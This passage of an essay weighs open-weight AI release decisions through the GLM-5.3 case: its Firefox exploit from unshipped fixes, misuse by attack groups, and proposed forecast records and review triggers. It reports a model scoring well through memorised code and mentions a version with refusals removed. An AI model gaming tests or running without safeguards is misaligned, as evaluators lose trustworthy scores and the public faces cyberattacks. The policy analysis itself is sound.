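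Irregular also found a reason to discount some scores. In a separate test, models had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model's memory of the code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot the change without being good at finding new flaws.

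In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built a web page that could read the files of anyone who visited it. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), this worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The model's weights were already public by then, so memorized training data can't explain the results. The same attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

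Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, disputes how much harm such abilities lead to. In early October he argued that little had changed more than a month after the release, and that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights would have been more or less fine. By the end of the month, security researchers had disclosed so many critical flaws that people spoke of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that the Firefox attack needs a victim to visit a prepared page, so the exploit is only one of several steps towards harm.

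Lambert treats the warnings as a falsifiable prediction that open models will cripple computer infrastructure. That is a useful test of the most alarming claims, but it is too demanding a test of whether a release was wrong. Z.ai's release would be wrong even if it did only somewhat more harm than good compared with hosting the model.

### Recorded misuse, and what would settle the question

As of early November, published reports of attacks with AI agents had not named GLM-5.3. The largest case began on 17 October, when a group linked to China attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days and got into at least nine. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) says that the agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that the security company CrowdStrike couldn't identify. Google has seen extortion gangs use the same agent software,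 ARTEX, since late August, about when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. But ARTEX also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the timing is weak evidence that the gangs used GLM-5.3.

To show that the release was a false negative, investigators would first have to trace attacks to GLM-5.3, for example through files on a seized server or transcripts like those CrowdStrike recovered. They would then have to exclude attacks that the same people could have carried out with Kimi K3 or a hosted model. Attacks after the release of the next comparable open model would count for less, because the attackers could have used that model instead. Finally, investigators would have to compare the remaining harm with the benefits the open weights provided beyond those of hosted access.

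Suppose that investigators trace $900 million of damage to the model and find that a third of it would have happened anyway, so the release caused $600 million. If the open weights also prevented $150 million of damage and brought $100 million of other benefits, the release did $350 million of net harm and was wrongful. If the traced damage were $300 million and the other assumptions stayed the same, the release would have done $50 million more good than harm. The benefits are also hard to count, but some are documented. Mozilla closed one of the holes on 27 October after the Firefox researchers found it with GLM-5.3 and reported it, although they might have been able to find it with hosted access alone.

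If nobody can trace individual attacks, comparing attacks across software products might help. If GLM-5.3 had an effect, attacks should have increased soon after August, most of all on software whose makers publish fixes long before users receive them. But other capable models came out in the same months and could have caused part of any increase.

### A record that others can check

Neither OpenAI in 2019 nor Z.ai in 2026 published estimates that outsiders could later compare with events. A developer can write such a record before it decides. For an open model with strong hacking skills, it might contain these entries:

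| Entry | Example | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger | 3%, compared with hosting the model | Judgement of an outside panel after two years |
| Visible harm | 10% chance that investigators trace an attack costing over $100 million to the model within a year | It happened or it didn't |
| Substitutes | 50% chance of an equally capable open model within five months, 90% within a year | Date on which another open model passes the same test |
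| Benefits | 70% chance that at least 200 security teams run the model within six months | Survey |

The decision depends on the first entry, but nobody can directly observe whether a release did more harm than good. The other entries are useful because they concern events that people can check. If the developer fears that the record would help attackers, it can deposit the text with an outside body and publish only a digital fingerprint, which can later be used to prove that the text hasn't changed.

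A developer that withholds a model should keep the same record, with estimates of what users will lose. It can count the access requests it turns down and watch what happens when somebody else publishes a comparable model, as the Brown students did with GPT-2. If people use that model widely for a year and no harm comes to light, the developer has some evidence that it was too cautious.

### Scoring 20 decisions

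A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Suppose a developer has made 20 decisions and for each one stated the chance of a traced attack within a year:

| Stated chance | Decisions | Attacks expected | Attacks that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20% | 6 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 3.7 | 6 |

The developer seems to have underestimated the danger, mainly in the middle group. But six or more attacks would occur about one time in eight even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, so the evidence is only suggestive.

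The Brier score also measures how well the forecasts distinguished risky models from safer ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated chance and the result, counting an attack as 1 and no attack as 0, so lower is better. The developer scored 0.198. Giving every model the same 30% chance, the actual frequency, would have scored 0.210, so the developer's forecasts were only slightly better than using the average.

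A developer can learn almost nothing about rare disasters from 20 decisions to release. If every release carried a 10% chance of disaster, the developer would still have a 12% chance of seeing none in 20. Twenty releases without a disaster rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 14% per release. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below 1.5%, the threshold in an earlier example with a catastrophic worst case, the developer would need about 198 releases without a disaster. If one reviewer estimates that one release in 100 leads to disaster and another estimates one in 1,000, 20 releases without a disaster favour the second estimate by a factor of only 1.2.

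Developers can pool their records to get a larger sample, though similar models would not count as independent trials. They can also score their predictions about the steps that lead to a disaster, since those steps happen much more often than the disaster itself. Within months, they can check a forecast of when an equally capable open model will appear. A developer that is regularly wrong about such dates has reason to distrust the risk estimates it based on them.

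### Events that should reopen a decision

A review date keeps a decision from lasting by default, but some events should bring the review forward:

| Event | Effect on a decision to withhold | Effect on a plan to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a comparable open model | Weakens it | Supports the plan |
| Running the model becomes much cheaper | Weakens it if users gain more than attackers | Calls for a new estimate of casual misuse |
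| Fine-tuning brings out a new dangerous ability | Strengthens it | Stops the plan until testers have repeated their work |
| Defenders have deployed their protection | Weakens it | Supports the plan |
| Defenders have missed their deadline | Strengthens it | Postpones publication if more time would help |

A developer can prepare for the first event by estimating its date. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by its account a similarly capable open model existed by September. Anthropic's cyber-related reason for keeping Mythos Preview's weights private is therefore weaker than it was in April, though Anthropic may still have other reasons, such as abilities the model has that GLM-5.3 lacks.

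The cost of running a model can change quickly. Tom's Hardware argues that GLM-5.3 without its refusals needs so much computing power that most casual attackers would be unable to run it. But Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers had the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combine two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A developer that publishes a large model because few people can run it should reconsider that reasoning before it releases a small version.

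GLM-5.3 shows what further training can do. Z.ai made it solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, and it scored zero on Anthropic's test of taking control of programs. A well-funded outsider could have attempted the same training, so a test of GLM-5.2 in June would have had to allow for the resulting improvement.

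Security fixes protect users only once they are installed. In the Firefox tests, Mozilla had already written the fixes, but the attack worked because they had not reached anyone's computer. A developer waiting for defenders to catch up before releasing weights should therefore measure the share of exposed machines with the fix installed. Counting the flaws that maintainers have repaired would overstate how well users are protected.

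Each event that would reopen a decision needs a numerical threshold and a person responsible for it. Without a threshold, a company can always conclude that the event hasn't happened. For example, "much cheaper" could mean that the cost of a standard task has fallen tenfold, and "comparable" could mean a score within five points on the same test.

### What a developer can still do after publication

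If one of these events involves weights that are already public, the developer can't undo the release, but it can reduce the harm. Deleting the files from hosting sites mainly stops casual users. ARTEX, which is software rather than a model, shows the limits of deleting files. Its author withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

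Helping defenders usually achieves more. The developer knows the model best, so it can use the model to look for flaws in widely used software and report them to the maintainers, as the Firefox researchers did. It can pay to fix programs that volunteers maintain. It can tell security teams which attack methods the model tends to use and what traces it leaves, and help investigators work out whether an attacker used it. If testers find a fault that causes accidents, the developer can publish a corrected version and warn users, most of whom have no reason to avoid the update.

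The developer can still withhold anything it has not published, such as a successor, a smaller version or the training methods that would make the old weights more dangerous. Misuse it detects on its own hosted service also gives it some evidence of what people may be doing with the downloaded copies.
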